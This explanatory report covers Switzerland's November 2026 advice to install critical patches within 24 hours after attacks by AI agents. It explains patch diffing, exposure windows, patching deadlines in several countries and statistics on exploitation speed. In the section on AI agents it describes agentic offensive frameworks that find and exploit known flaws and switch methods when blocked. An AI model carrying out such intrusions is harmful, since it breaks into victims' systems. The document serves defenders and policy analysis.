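# Switzerland's advice to install critical patches within 24 hours, issued after the AI-agent cyberattacks of November 2026

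## What patching is and who issued the Swiss advice

On 24 November 2026 the Swiss Federal Office for Cybersecurity advised companies in Switzerland to install critical security updates for internet-facing systems as soon as possible, and within 24 hours of release at the latest. The advice drew attention because it appeared in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the office's notice confirming the country's first cyberattacks with AI agents, and because every such attack the office then knew of had succeeded.

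The office goes by its German abbreviation, BACS. Its English name is National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which a British agency also uses. The trade outlet Inside IT put the attacks' 100% success rate in the headline of *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026). Kleinschmidt's article for the news site Watson, *«Wendepunkt»: Erstmals greifen KI-Agenten kritische Infrastrukturen in der Schweiz an* (2026), led with the German word for "turning point". Abdullahi's *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (2026) gave the 24-hour limit the same prominence as the attacks. The reported success rate soon fell. Constantin's *Swiss cyber chief* (2026) reported that two days after the notice, the director of BACS spoke of four break-ins in five cases, and Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported three successes among ten institutions.

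### The life of a flaw

A patch, also called a security update, is a software update that removes a security flaw. For example, a researcher might discover on 1 March that a company's VPN gateway, the device through which staff log in from home, lets in anyone who types a very long user name. Like a web server or webmail, the gateway is an internet-facing system, meaning that anyone on the internet can reach it. Staff need this to log in from anywhere, but it also lets an attacker try the login page without first getting into the company's network. BACS's 24-hour advice applies only to internet-facing systems.

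BACS asks anyone who finds a flaw to report it first to the maker or the system's owner, and offers to mediate if the answer is poor or never comes. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder and maker keep the flaw quiet until a patch is ready, then publish it. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, set a time limit in its cybersecurity ordinance, the *Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit* (2025), under which BACS gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw. BACS can shorten that period if the flaw endangers critical infrastructure (services the country depends on, such as power, water and telecoms), if it affects widely used systems, or if attackers are already using it or could do so very easily. It can extend the period if a fix is unusually laborious, and it can warn operators of critical infrastructure before a patch exists. If the maker misses the deadline, BACS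 may publish the flaw anyway.

The maker gets 90 days to fix a flaw and the customer gets one day to install the patch because, if all goes well, no attacker knows about the flaw during the 90 days, whereas any attacker can know about it after publication. But Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned makers in *Handhabung von Schwachstellen* that attackers may have found a flaw themselves or bought the knowledge, in which case a maker's silence hurts its customers. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

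In the invented case the secret holds, and the maker releases a patch on Tuesday, 21 April. With it comes an advisory, a short public text that names the product, the affected versions and the kind of flaw. The flaw also has a CVE number, an entry in a public list that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name; CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. From this point on the gateway flaw is a known vulnerability. (A flaw can also become known before there is a patch, if a finder loses patience and publishes, or if someone catches attackers using it.)

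Most entries also get a CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 for how severe the flaw is. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password, and how much control it gives. An attack that works over the internet, needs no password and gives full control of the device typically scores 9.8, and any score of 9.0 or higher is labelled "critical". The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Attackers never use many of the flaws that score 9.8 but constantly use some that score 6, so a company that patches strictly in order of score will fix some flaws that nobody is attacking before others that are under attack.

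On Thursday, 23 April, a criminal group finishes a working attack on the gateway and starts using it. One of the gateway's users, a company that began preparing on Tuesday, installs the patch on Monday, 27 April.

### Why a patch also helps attackers

The group got its attack working in two days without having known about the flaw beforehand, and the patch was probably its best source of information about it. A patch changes part of a program, so anyone with the old and new versions can compare them and look for the flaw where they differ.

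Finding what a patch changed is almost trivial when the software's source code is public, because anyone can read the change, sometimes before the finished update reaches customers. For other software, the attacker has only the machine code, and must first make it readable with a disassembler and then compare the two versions function by function. Most functions are identical. In the gateway, one function in the login code has a new check that rejects user names over 256 characters. The attacker can infer that the old version had no such check, send it a longer name, and watch what happens. Turning a crash into control of the device may still take skill and time, but the attacker now has a few lines to study instead of a whole program.

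The maker can't do much about this. Leaving details out of the advisory slows attackers a little, but it also makes it harder for customers to judge how urgent the update is. The maker also can't limit the patch to honest customers, because attackers can buy a gateway too. Releasing the patch therefore makes customers who install it safer but, for a while, puts those who haven't installed it at greater risk than before.

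### The window of exposure

The window of exposure is the time between the first possible attack and the installation of the patch. If an attack first becomes possible on day *E* and the company installs the patch on day *I*, both counted from the patch's release, the window lasts *I* − *E* days. If *I* comes before *E*, there is no window.

For the gateway, *E* is 2 and *I* is 6, so the company was exposed for 4 days. If it had installed the patch within 24 hours, *I* would have been at most 1, and this flaw would never have exposed it. Suppose instead that the group had found the flaw on its own and had been using it for 10 days before the patch came out. Then *E* is −10 and the window is 16 days. Patching within 24 hours would shorten the window only to 11 days, because 10 of those days passed before there was a patch to install.

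A patching deadline is the longest time a rule or piece of advice allows between a starting event, such as a patch's release, and the fix. It limits *I* but does not affect *E*, so how much a one-day deadline prevents depends heavily on how often *E* falls between day 1 and the day organisations would otherwise have patched.

Outsiders can't usually observe *E*. Researchers instead measure the time to exploit, which runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. This time is negative for zero-days. An attack can be possible, and even under way, well before anyone notices it, so windows calculated from first known use are probably too short.

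### Why installing takes days

The company needed until Monday to install the patch, even though it was free and the danger was real. Downloading and installing an update on one gateway may take under an hour, and most of the delay comes before that.

First, someone has to read the advisory and find out whether the company has the product, which versions it runs, and where. Large organisations often lack a complete list of their own systems, so a gateway that a branch office bought five years ago may be unrecorded. A flaw in a shared component such as Log4j can also affect dozens of products that can't be identified by name as containing it. Many smaller firms rely on an outside provider to manage such devices and have to wait their turn among its other customers.

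The next step is testing, because updates sometimes change a setting or stop an older program from connecting. A careful administrator installs the patch on a spare device, checks that people can still log in, and prepares a way to return to the old version. The administrator then schedules the installation. Many organisations make changes only during maintenance windows, which are agreed hours, often at night or on a weekend, when an interruption does the least harm. Patching usually causes an interruption because the new code takes effect only after a restart, and restarting the gateway disconnects everyone working through it. Organisations that have paid for a second gateway can avoid this by switching to it during the restart.

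Companies that can't patch at once can use a mitigation, a step that blocks an attack without installing the patch. The company could have taken the gateway offline on Tuesday afternoon, or restricted it to an "allow list" of known addresses. BACS recommends such restrictions for exposed systems in general, along with geo-blocking, which refuses connections from particular countries. A mitigation can take minutes and doesn't depend on the maker having finished a patch, which makes it the main defence against a zero-day. In this case, it would also have stopped staff from working from home.

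A patch doesn't remove an intruder, either. If the group got in on Friday, it may have created its own account, which would still work after Monday's update. A company that was exposed for any time before patching should also search for signs of a break-in, which can easily take longer than installing the update.

### BACS and its powers

BACS grew out of an existing cybersecurity centre, which became a federal office and moved to the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport on 1 January 2024. The Federal Council had decided on both changes in December 2022. Florian Schütz, who had headed the centre, became the director of BACS. The office warns the public about threats, receives incident reports, analyses attacks and weaknesses, helps operators of critical infrastructure deal with attacks, and coordinates the national cyberstrategy.

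Most of this is advice and help, and the 24-hour limit is advice too. BACS can't fine a company for taking three weeks to install a critical update. Nor does it set the rules for the federal government's own IT security. The centre was in charge of that security until the end of 2023, but BACS now says a specialised service in the State Secretariat for Security Policy is responsible for the guidelines.

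BACS can give binding orders on reporting attacks. According to its *Reporting obligation*, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks to it within 24 hours of discovering them since April 2025, and have 14 more days to complete the report. The duty applies to universities, public authorities, banks and hospitals, among others, but only for serious attacks, such as those that endanger operations, leak data or involve blackmail. Individuals responsible for a failure to report have been liable to fines of up to 100,000 Swiss francs since October 2025, according to *Failure to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, a guide by the law firm CMS. BACS files a criminal complaint only after two deadlines have passed, the second set in a formal order.

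The advice to patch within 24 hours is separate from the 24-hour limit for reporting attacks. Operators must report an attack within 24 hours of discovering it and can be fined if they don't. The patching period starts when a maker releases an update, and there is no penalty for missing it. BACS recommends the limit because it judges that waiting is dangerous.

When the government drafted the reporting duty, it deliberately left binding minimum security standards for critical infrastructure out of the bill. Some sectors have their own rules, such as the electricity industry's legally defined protection levels, but there is no general Swiss patching law for BACS to enforce. A later draft law would let BACS collect and pass on information about threats more quickly. *New draft law*, an article on that draft in the retailer Digitec's magazine, says operators would remain responsible for securing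 their systems.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps and uses tools to carry them out with little human direction. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, and the model proposes a command. Software connected to the model runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, has nothing left to try, or runs out of time or money.

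BACS calls the software in the Swiss cases "agentic offensive frameworks", meaning AI agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. Security testers hired by a system's owner use them to find weaknesses, and attackers use the same programs to break in. BACS names two openly available frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI.

Automated attack tools are decades old, but they work differently from AI agents. An ordinary scanner works through a fixed list of checks. It sends a request to the gateway's login page, reads the version number in the reply, looks that up in a table of known vulnerabilities, records any match and moves on to the next address. Some tools also launch a ready-made attack when they find a match, and worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have done this without human help since the 1980s. These tools are very fast, but if a firewall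 in front of the gateway drops every request with an overlong user name, they fail, and a person has to work out why.

An agent receives the failure as text, and its model may generate a new step, such as disguising the request, trying the gateway's default password, or examining the webmail server next to it instead. BACS describes roughly this behaviour. It says agents often need only a fraction of the time a human would take to find and exploit vulnerable systems, and can switch to another known attack method when they meet a defence.

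BACS mentions default and easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities, but not agents finding zero-days in the Swiss attacks. On this account, agents mostly change how fast old methods reach a given victim. A human crew with one working attack and a thousand unpatched gateways can't attack them all at once, so a small firm far down the list might have had weeks before anyone got to it. Agents working in parallel get through the list faster, so the period when the small firm is likely to be attacked probably begins much closer to *E* than it used to.

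Faster patching closes only some of these routes. An agent that guesses a password does not exploit a flaw that a patch could fix. Against password guessing, BACS recommends multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or passkeys, which replace the password.

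## Patching deadlines before 2026

Governments and industry bodies had been setting patching deadlines for more than twenty years before BACS asked for 24 hours. In 2004 the card company Visa gave merchants a month. By the end of 2023 Australia's cyber agency was allowing two days for some patches on internet-facing systems. These deadlines aren't directly comparable, because they start from different events. A 15-day deadline that starts when a government scanner finds a flaw ends later than a 30-day deadline that starts when the patch is released, if the scanner finds the flaw more than 15 days after the release. The rules also differ in which systems they cover and whether they are mandatory.

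### Microsoft's monthly cycle and the card industry's month

Until October 2003, Microsoft released security patches on Wednesdays, in any week when it had some ready. On 9 October its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that patches would come at most once a month, except in emergencies, when the company would still release them almost immediately. He called the old schedule "very unpredictable" and said customers had asked for something steadier (Naraine, *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*, 2003). The first monthly batch came within a week and fixed five new Windows flaws, four of them critical (Fisher, *Microsoft Issues Critical Windows, Exchange Updates*, 2003). The regular day became the second Tuesday of the month (eWeek, *Microsoft Delivers on Security Promises*, 2003), which administrators came to call Patch Tuesday. Microsoft still kept to the cycle twenty years later and said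 it would continue (*Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday*, 2023).

Patch Tuesday sets the day Microsoft publishes patches, but customers can install them whenever they like. Still, it shaped what customers considered normal. Fisher reported that Microsoft promoted the change as a way to give companies more time to test and install patches. A company could now plan one round of testing and one restart per month instead of up to four or five. The schedule also delayed some finished fixes. Second Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so a fix that just misses one batch can wait about a month. The delay does little harm while nobody else knows about the flaw, and the exception for emergencies covers cases where somebody does.

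The payment-card industry made a one-month deadline a rule in December 2004. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2004) required companies to install relevant security patches within one month of release. It applied to Visa's member banks, and to merchants and service providers that store, process or transmit card data. It covered every server, application and network device in, or connected to, the part of the network that holds card data. PCI DSS isn't a law, but card companies impose it by contract, so a shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to comply.

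The same document shows why the limit was a month. Before installing a patch, a company had to test it, record its likely impact, get management's approval and prepare a way to undo the change. A company with many systems could easily need most of the month for this.

Over the next twenty years the limit stayed at a month but came to cover fewer patches. By 2010, when the PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard, published its guide *Navigating PCI DSS*, the limit applied only to critical patches. The Council also let companies patch public-facing systems and databases first and take up to three months over less critical devices. The Council warned in the same guide that attackers were using exploits published within an hour of a flaw's discovery, so it can't have thought a month was fast enough to stop every attack.

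Version 4.0 of the standard, from March 2022, applied the limit more widely. *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024) announced that, after feedback from companies, the Council had gone back to critical vulnerabilities only. Companies also have some say in what counts as critical, since they may rank vulnerabilities by the risk to their own systems and needn't accept anyone else's rating, according to the Council's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities*.

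### The US directives

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues patching rules for the federal government as "binding operational directives" (BODs). Federal law requires civilian departments and agencies to comply. The directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

The first such patching rule, BOD 15-01, dates from May 2015. It gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on their internet-facing systems, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that this requirement was new. The 30 days ran from a weekly report that told each agency what government scanners had found, so a flaw found just after one report could wait almost a week before that period began.

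CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced that rule in 2019. It allows 15 calendar days for critical vulnerabilities and 30 for "high" ones, the next level down on the CVSS scale. Both periods start when CISA's scanner first detects the flaw on an agency's system, not when the patch is released or the agency is notified. Since June 2019, CISA has sent an alert within 24 hours of detection.

The maker of the invented VPN gateway released a patch on 21 April. If CISA's scanner had found the flaw on a federal agency's device on 25 April, the agency would have had until 10 May to fix it, 19 days after the release. If the scanner had never found the flaw, the deadline would never have been set. The scanner could easily miss a flaw because it handled only fixed IPv4 addresses, not IPv6 addresses or changing ones. The directive doesn't cover systems that staff can reach only through a VPN, but it does cover the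 VPN gateway itself.

When an agency misses the deadline, CISA sends it a partly completed plan, and the agency has three working days to fill in what is holding up the fix, what it is doing in the meantime and when it expects to finish. If the delay continues, CISA can take the matter to the agency's senior leadership, but the agency doesn't pay a fine. According to MeriTalk's *New BOD Requires Agencies to Fix Critical Vulnerabilities in 15 Days*, the government presented the two limits as the latest acceptable dates, not as targets. CISA also recommended the 15-day limit to organisations in general, in *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems*, but had no power to impose it on them.

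BOD 19-02 sorts flaws by severity, which is a poor guide to which ones attackers will use. CISA addressed this on 3 November 2021 with *BOD 22-01*, which created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and there is a clear fix, such as an update from the maker. A published demonstration of a possible attack isn't enough evidence.

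CISA argued for the change mainly on grounds of effort, since attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Some damaging attacks also combined several flaws with modest severity scores, using one to get in and another to gain more control.

The new directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines in cases of grave risk. The rule covers all software and hardware on federal information systems, including systems hosted by outside companies and systems that aren't reachable from the internet. CISA grants no waivers, and an agency that can't apply the fix in time must take the affected system off its network. BOD 19-02 stayed in force. Businesses and state and local governments don't have to follow the catalog, but CISA (2021) strongly recommended that they prioritize its entries.

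A deadline that starts when a flaw enters the catalog necessarily starts after the first attack. A criminal group began attacking the invented gateway on 23 April. If CISA had received evidence on the 24th and listed the flaw on the 25th, the default deadline would have been 9 May, which is 18 days after the patch and 16 days after the first attack. CISA aims to list a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence, so most of that gap comes from the two weeks themselves. They were long by CISA's own figures, too. It estimated that of the vulnerabilities that attackers do use, 42% are in use on the day of disclosure and half within two days. (The United States moved to a three-day rule only in 2026, with BOD 26-04.)

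The catalog works well for showing agencies which flaws to fix first and for getting them to fix old ones they had neglected. It helps much less if an organisation wants to patch flaws before anyone attacks them, because it is designed to list only flaws that attackers have already exploited.

### Britain's 14 and five days, Australia's 48 hours

Britain runs a certification scheme for basic security called Cyber Essentials. Version 3.2 of the British NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* requirements, published in April 2025, gives certified organisations 14 days from release to install certain updates. The deadline applies if the maker calls the flaw critical or high risk, if the flaw's CVSS score is 7 or above, or if the maker gives no information about severity. If one update fixes several flaws and any of them is serious, the deadline applies to the whole update. The rule covers laptops and phones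 as well as servers and firewalls.

Certification is generally voluntary. But the British government requires it for some public contracts, and suppliers must then renew it every year, according to its procurement notice *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*.

The British NCSC asks for faster patching in its separate guidance on vulnerability management, from early 2024. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* gives the periods as five days for internet-facing services and software, a week for operating systems and applications, and two weeks for systems that are internal or have no outside network connection. These periods are for ordinary updates, and organisations should shorten them considerably when attacks are widespread. The security company Qualys (2024) measured its customers' patching against the same five-day period, counted from release.

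This guidance is not binding, but the NCSC tries to discourage delay. It wants organisations to install updates by default, automatically if possible, and to leave any decision not to update to senior management. It accepts that not updating a system can be rational, for instance if the organisation will soon retire it and the flaw is hard to reach. It is less accepting of organisations that skip updates because they are short of staff or worried about compatibility.

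In 2025 a British company could leave its VPN gateway unpatched for 13 days and keep its Cyber Essentials certificate, even though the NCSC's own guidance recommended patching within five days. Cyber Essentials sets a minimum that a small firm can pass or fail, whereas the guidance describes good practice.

Australia had gone further by then. The Essential Eight is a set of eight basic protective measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It has three "maturity levels", each stricter than the last. It normally allows two weeks to patch online services and the operating systems of internet-facing servers and network devices. Before November 2023, the deadline was 48 hours only if a working exploit existed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) then extended the 48-hour deadline, at all three levels, to every flaw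 that the maker rates critical, even without a working exploit.

Of these rules, this one is the closest predecessor of the Swiss advice. It singles out critical flaws on internet-facing systems and applies even without evidence of attacks. An organisation that can't install the patch can meet the limit with a mitigation instead.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) first published its patching guidance in 2011 and added the new limits in November 2023, citing the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw. The guidance tells organisations to expect attack code for a flaw in an online service within 48 hours of the flaw becoming public, and sometimes within 24. By that reasoning, even the 48-hour limit would sometimes be too long.

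ASD also relaxed some deadlines to compensate. Organisations at the upper two levels got a month instead of two weeks to patch workstations and non-internet-facing servers. I think this is the more instructive half of the change, because ASD treated patching capacity as limited and moved it to where attacks are most likely.

The Essential Eight is guidance for most organisations, but a separate government policy requires federal departments to follow it. Organisations also take time to adopt tighter limits. The *Baseline for Vulnerability Management*, a checklist from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), recommends the British NCSC's principles but still gives the older Australian limit, under which the 48-hour deadline applies only if an exploit exists.

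| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts at | Systems | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (2004) | One month; later only for critical flaws | Patch release | Systems that hold card data or connect to those that do | Yes, by contract |
| BOD 15-01 (2015) | 30 days for critical flaws | Weekly scan report | Internet-facing federal systems | Yes, for US civilian agencies |
| BOD 19-02 (2019) | 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high | First detection by CISA's scanner | Internet-facing federal systems | Yes, for US civilian agencies |
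| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Two weeks by default; six months for CVE numbers from before 2021 | Listing in the KEV catalog | All federal information systems | Yes, for US civilian agencies |
| Essential Eight (November 2023) | 48 hours if critical or if an exploit exists, otherwise two weeks | Patch release | Online services, internet-facing servers and network devices | Only for federal departments |
| British NCSC guidance (2024) | Five days | Patch release | Internet-facing services and software | No |
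| Cyber Essentials 3.2 (2025) | 14 days for critical and high-risk flaws | Patch release | All devices and software in the certificate's scope | Only for certified organisations |

The company in the invented case patched its gateway on 27 April, six days after the release and four days after attacks began. This would have met the deadlines in PCI DSS, Cyber Essentials and all three US directives, but missed the British five-day deadline by one day and the Australian 48-hour deadline by four days.

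### Why two to four weeks seemed reasonable

The British NCSC says in a note to the Cyber Essentials requirements that taking longer than 14 days to patch would be a serious security risk, while a shorter period "may not be practical". A small firm whose IT provider visits every other week could not meet a deadline much shorter than 14 days without changing how it works.

Waiting can also be the safer choice, because updates sometimes break things. Testing a patch for two weeks has some probability *q* of catching a fault that would cost *C*. During those two weeks, there is some probability *p* that an attacker uses the flaw, at a cost of *L*. Waiting is better on average if *qC* is greater than *pL*. With invented numbers, if testing catches a 20,000-franc fault in one patch in 50, it saves an average of 400 francs per patch. If a break-in would cost a million francs, waiting is better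 only if the chance of an attack in those two weeks is below 1 in 2,500.

For a randomly chosen flaw on an internal server, the chance may well be lower than that, since CISA estimates that attackers use fewer than 4% of flaws. For a critical flaw on an internet-facing gateway, it is probably much higher. This is a good reason to set different deadlines for different systems, as Britain and Australia did. It also means that a norm of two to four weeks that is sensible when attackers are slow can become too long when they speed up, even if patches are no more reliable than before.

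ASD favoured fast patching for flaws under attack, judging that the protection far outweighs the small risk of having to undo a patch. It suggested that large organisations test updates on a separate copy of their systems, and that smaller ones might skip testing and make sure they can return to the old version. It also wanted organisations to keep patching during "change freezes", periods such as the end of the financial year when they avoid altering their systems, and to keep to the 48-hour deadline for internet-facing systems.

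ASD gave operators of critical infrastructure more leeway. Their industrial control systems often have to run without interruption, and they may conclude that patching is riskier than leaving a flaw in place. ASD advised those operators to use other protections, such as monitoring the network or isolating the vulnerable system.

### Emergency orders

All of these are standing deadlines, which also apply to flaws found after the rule takes effect. CISA can also issue emergency directives. FedRAMP (2022), the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use, lists both these and binding operational directives as orders that agencies must carry out. An emergency directive typically concerns one flaw or one group of products and can require much faster action.

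In July 2020 CISA ordered agencies to deal with a critical Windows flaw within 24 hours. The flaw affected servers that translate internet names into addresses. Agencies could install Microsoft's patch or change a setting that blocked the attack. Microsoft had released the patch two days before the order, so the deadline fell about three days after release.

On Friday, 19 January 2024, before a patch existed for the flaws in Ivanti's VPN gateways, CISA told agencies to apply a mitigation by the end of Monday. On 31 January it ordered them to disconnect the gateways by the end of 2 February. In September 2025, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA ordered agencies to install the new updates by the end of the following day. For firewalls that stayed in use, agencies also had to install each later update within 48 hours of its release.

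CISA had demanded patching within 24 hours six years before BACS did in November 2026, but only from federal agencies and only for a single flaw that it had judged dangerous enough for an emergency order. BACS asked companies in general to install every critical update to an internet-facing system within 24 hours, without a separate notice that a particular flaw was urgent.

An agency can meet an occasional emergency order by cancelling meetings and keeping people at work over a weekend. But to meet a standing 24-hour limit, a company needs someone who reads advisories every day, including Sundays and holidays, and who has permission to restart the gateway without waiting for the next maintenance window.

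## How quickly flaws are attacked and how slowly they are fixed

A deadline of two to four weeks works if attackers usually take longer than that to start using a flaw and organisations meet the deadline. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 undermine both assumptions. But the best-known figures on attack speed are easy to misread, and some are of little use for estimating how much a one-day deadline would help.

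### How soon attacks begin

Google and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, publish a widely quoted series on the time between a patch's release and the first observed attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that the average was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, which Google takes to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists.

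This figure is a mean, and a few very early attacks can pull it below zero. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws 10 days after each is patched, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, yet companies had 10 days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The share of flaws that attackers had used by a given day is more useful for judging a deadline.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, measures the time from the day a flaw's CVE entry is published to the earliest evidence of an attack. It uses its own list of flaws with evidence of real attacks, which is about three times as long as CISA's KEV catalog. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported 884 flaws with first evidence of attack in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reported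 495 such flaws for the first half of 2026, with 23.43% attacked on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to evidence of attack fell from 120 days to 80.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day, or before publication | 254 (29%) | 114 (23%) |
| CVE entry still unpublished | 2 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |
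| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| Over 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The share of flaws under attack by publication day rose in 2025 and then fell back, so these figures don't show a steady move towards zero-days. The bigger change is in flaws first attacked between 1 and 31 days after publication, which numbered 80 in all of 2025 and 75 in only six months of 2026. These are the flaws for which fast patching can prevent an attack, so they matter for deadlines.

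This covers only one half-year, though, and VulnCheck itself judged that early exploitation was holding steady. When it grouped flaws by publication date instead, it found that about 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, close to its counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

The CVE date is also an imperfect starting point. If a maker releases a patch on Monday and the CVE entry appears on Thursday, an attack on Wednesday falls into the "before publication" group, even though customers had two days to patch. So some of the flaws in the top row of the table were probably not zero-days.

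Google's mean of −7 days and VulnCheck's median of 120 days both describe 2025, and the gap is too large to be explained only by the different events they count from. VulnCheck's list includes 111 flaws that attackers first used more than four years after publication, which would add over 180 days to its mean. Google must be averaging a very different set of flaws, with few or none first attacked so late. Mandiant (2026) bases the metrics in M-Trends on its own investigations of targeted attacks, although Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* credits the time-to-exploit figure to Google's threat intelligence group. Spies and well-funded criminals probably use zero-days more often than the attackers an ordinary firm faces, so a sample of targeted attacks would make the average company's position look worse than it is.

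The most extreme figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that matches CVE entries with exploits. According to the security company StackHawk, the site's average time to exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to −23 hours in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the site put the share of zero-days at 73.2%, about three times VulnCheck's figure, and that it predicted the time to exploit would eventually drop to one minute.

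These numbers deserve less weight. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, pointed out that the site defined its measure in two ways, one ending with a real attack and the other with the availability of an exploit. Jericho also objected that a CVE entry can appear long after disclosure, which makes ordinary flaws look like zero-days, and that hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in 2018. The site counted 320 zero-days in 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database Jericho works on, had 89. Jericho has an interest in promoting a competing product, but the objection about dates is sound.

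Another reason to distrust the newest points on such a chart is that a flaw published in January can't show a year's delay by the summer. If a researcher groups exploited flaws by year of publication, the latest group contains only those that attackers used quickly, and the slower ones are added later. This probably explains part of the site's finding that no exploited flaw from the current year had stayed unused for more than six weeks.

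The number of dangerous flaws is also growing. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. Robinson (2025), in *Time to next exploit*, found that between January and May 2025, a flaw that attackers later used appeared every two days on average. At that rate, about seven more appear before a 14-day deadline for patching the first one expires. No company runs all the affected products, but someone at each company has to check whether it runs any of them.

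### How long organisations take to patch

The most detailed figures on repair come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, known as the DBIR, an annual study that combines data from almost a hundred contributors. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Excluding breaches that began with mistakes or misuse by insiders, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of cases, up from 20% the year before. This made exploitation the most common way in for the first time.

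Stolen passwords, previously the most common way in, fell from 22% to 13% of breaches, partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker invents a story, often over the phone, to talk someone into giving access. Without the new category, passwords would have stood at 16%. Attackers also misused passwords at some point in 39% of breaches, including some where they had first got in another way. The 31% covers any exploited flaw, whether or not a patch existed, so it is an upper limit on the breaches that faster patching could have stopped at the point of entry.

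To measure repair times, Verizon looked at the flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, all of which organisations have a strong reason to fix. It counted every listed flaw, old or new, that scanners found at more than 13,000 organisations. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these, down from 38% a year earlier. They had fixed 58% on only some systems and had left 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12%. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

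"Completely" is a strict test. If a company patches 999 of its 1,000 laptops, the flaw counts as only partly fixed, and the measured time keeps increasing until the last laptop is patched. The measure is still sensible, since an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. CISA cited both figures when it issued a new patching directive in June 2026, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

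Organisations' workload grew as they slowed down, so the delay wasn't due to doing less. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one system. The yearly total grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations in the data hardly changed from year to year.

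Verizon used these records to draw a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still open after each week. In 2025, 35% were still open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024. The curve levelled off at about 9%, or 47 million cases in which a known flaw under attack looked likely to stay unpatched. The backlog at day 28 was 184 million cases, up from 31 million in 2022.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a much shorter repair time from the same Qualys data, with an unchanged median of 9 days between detection and fix. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days because it is the typical time to fix one flaw on one system, whereas Verizon's figure is the typical time until an organisation has patched every affected system it owns.

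Verizon says the survival curve starts when a flaw is detected, but Abbasi says it starts when the flaw is listed in the KEV catalog. If Abbasi is right, many of these flaws had been public for some time before day 0, and the delay between a patch's release and its installation was longer than the curve suggests.

For a one-day deadline, the first week of the curve matters most. By day 7, between 60% and 70% of the flaws were still open, and that share barely changed in four years, whatever organisations spent on tools and staff. Verizon suggested that this may be a kind of "speed of light", a limit on how fast people can patch when they have to assess, approve and schedule each change. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, as saying, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

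The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The Qualys records cover all kinds of systems, including laptops that employees switch off for a fortnight and internal servers that staff are reluctant to restart. A company could patch its one VPN gateway on the day of release, take six weeks to patch its laptops, and look slow in Verizon's figures. The data are strong evidence that organisations can't patch everything within days, but much weaker evidence about whether they could patch a short list of exposed systems that quickly.

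Some organisations also patch flaws before they are added to the KEV catalog. They did so in 63.7 million cases in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, but the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 17% to 12%.

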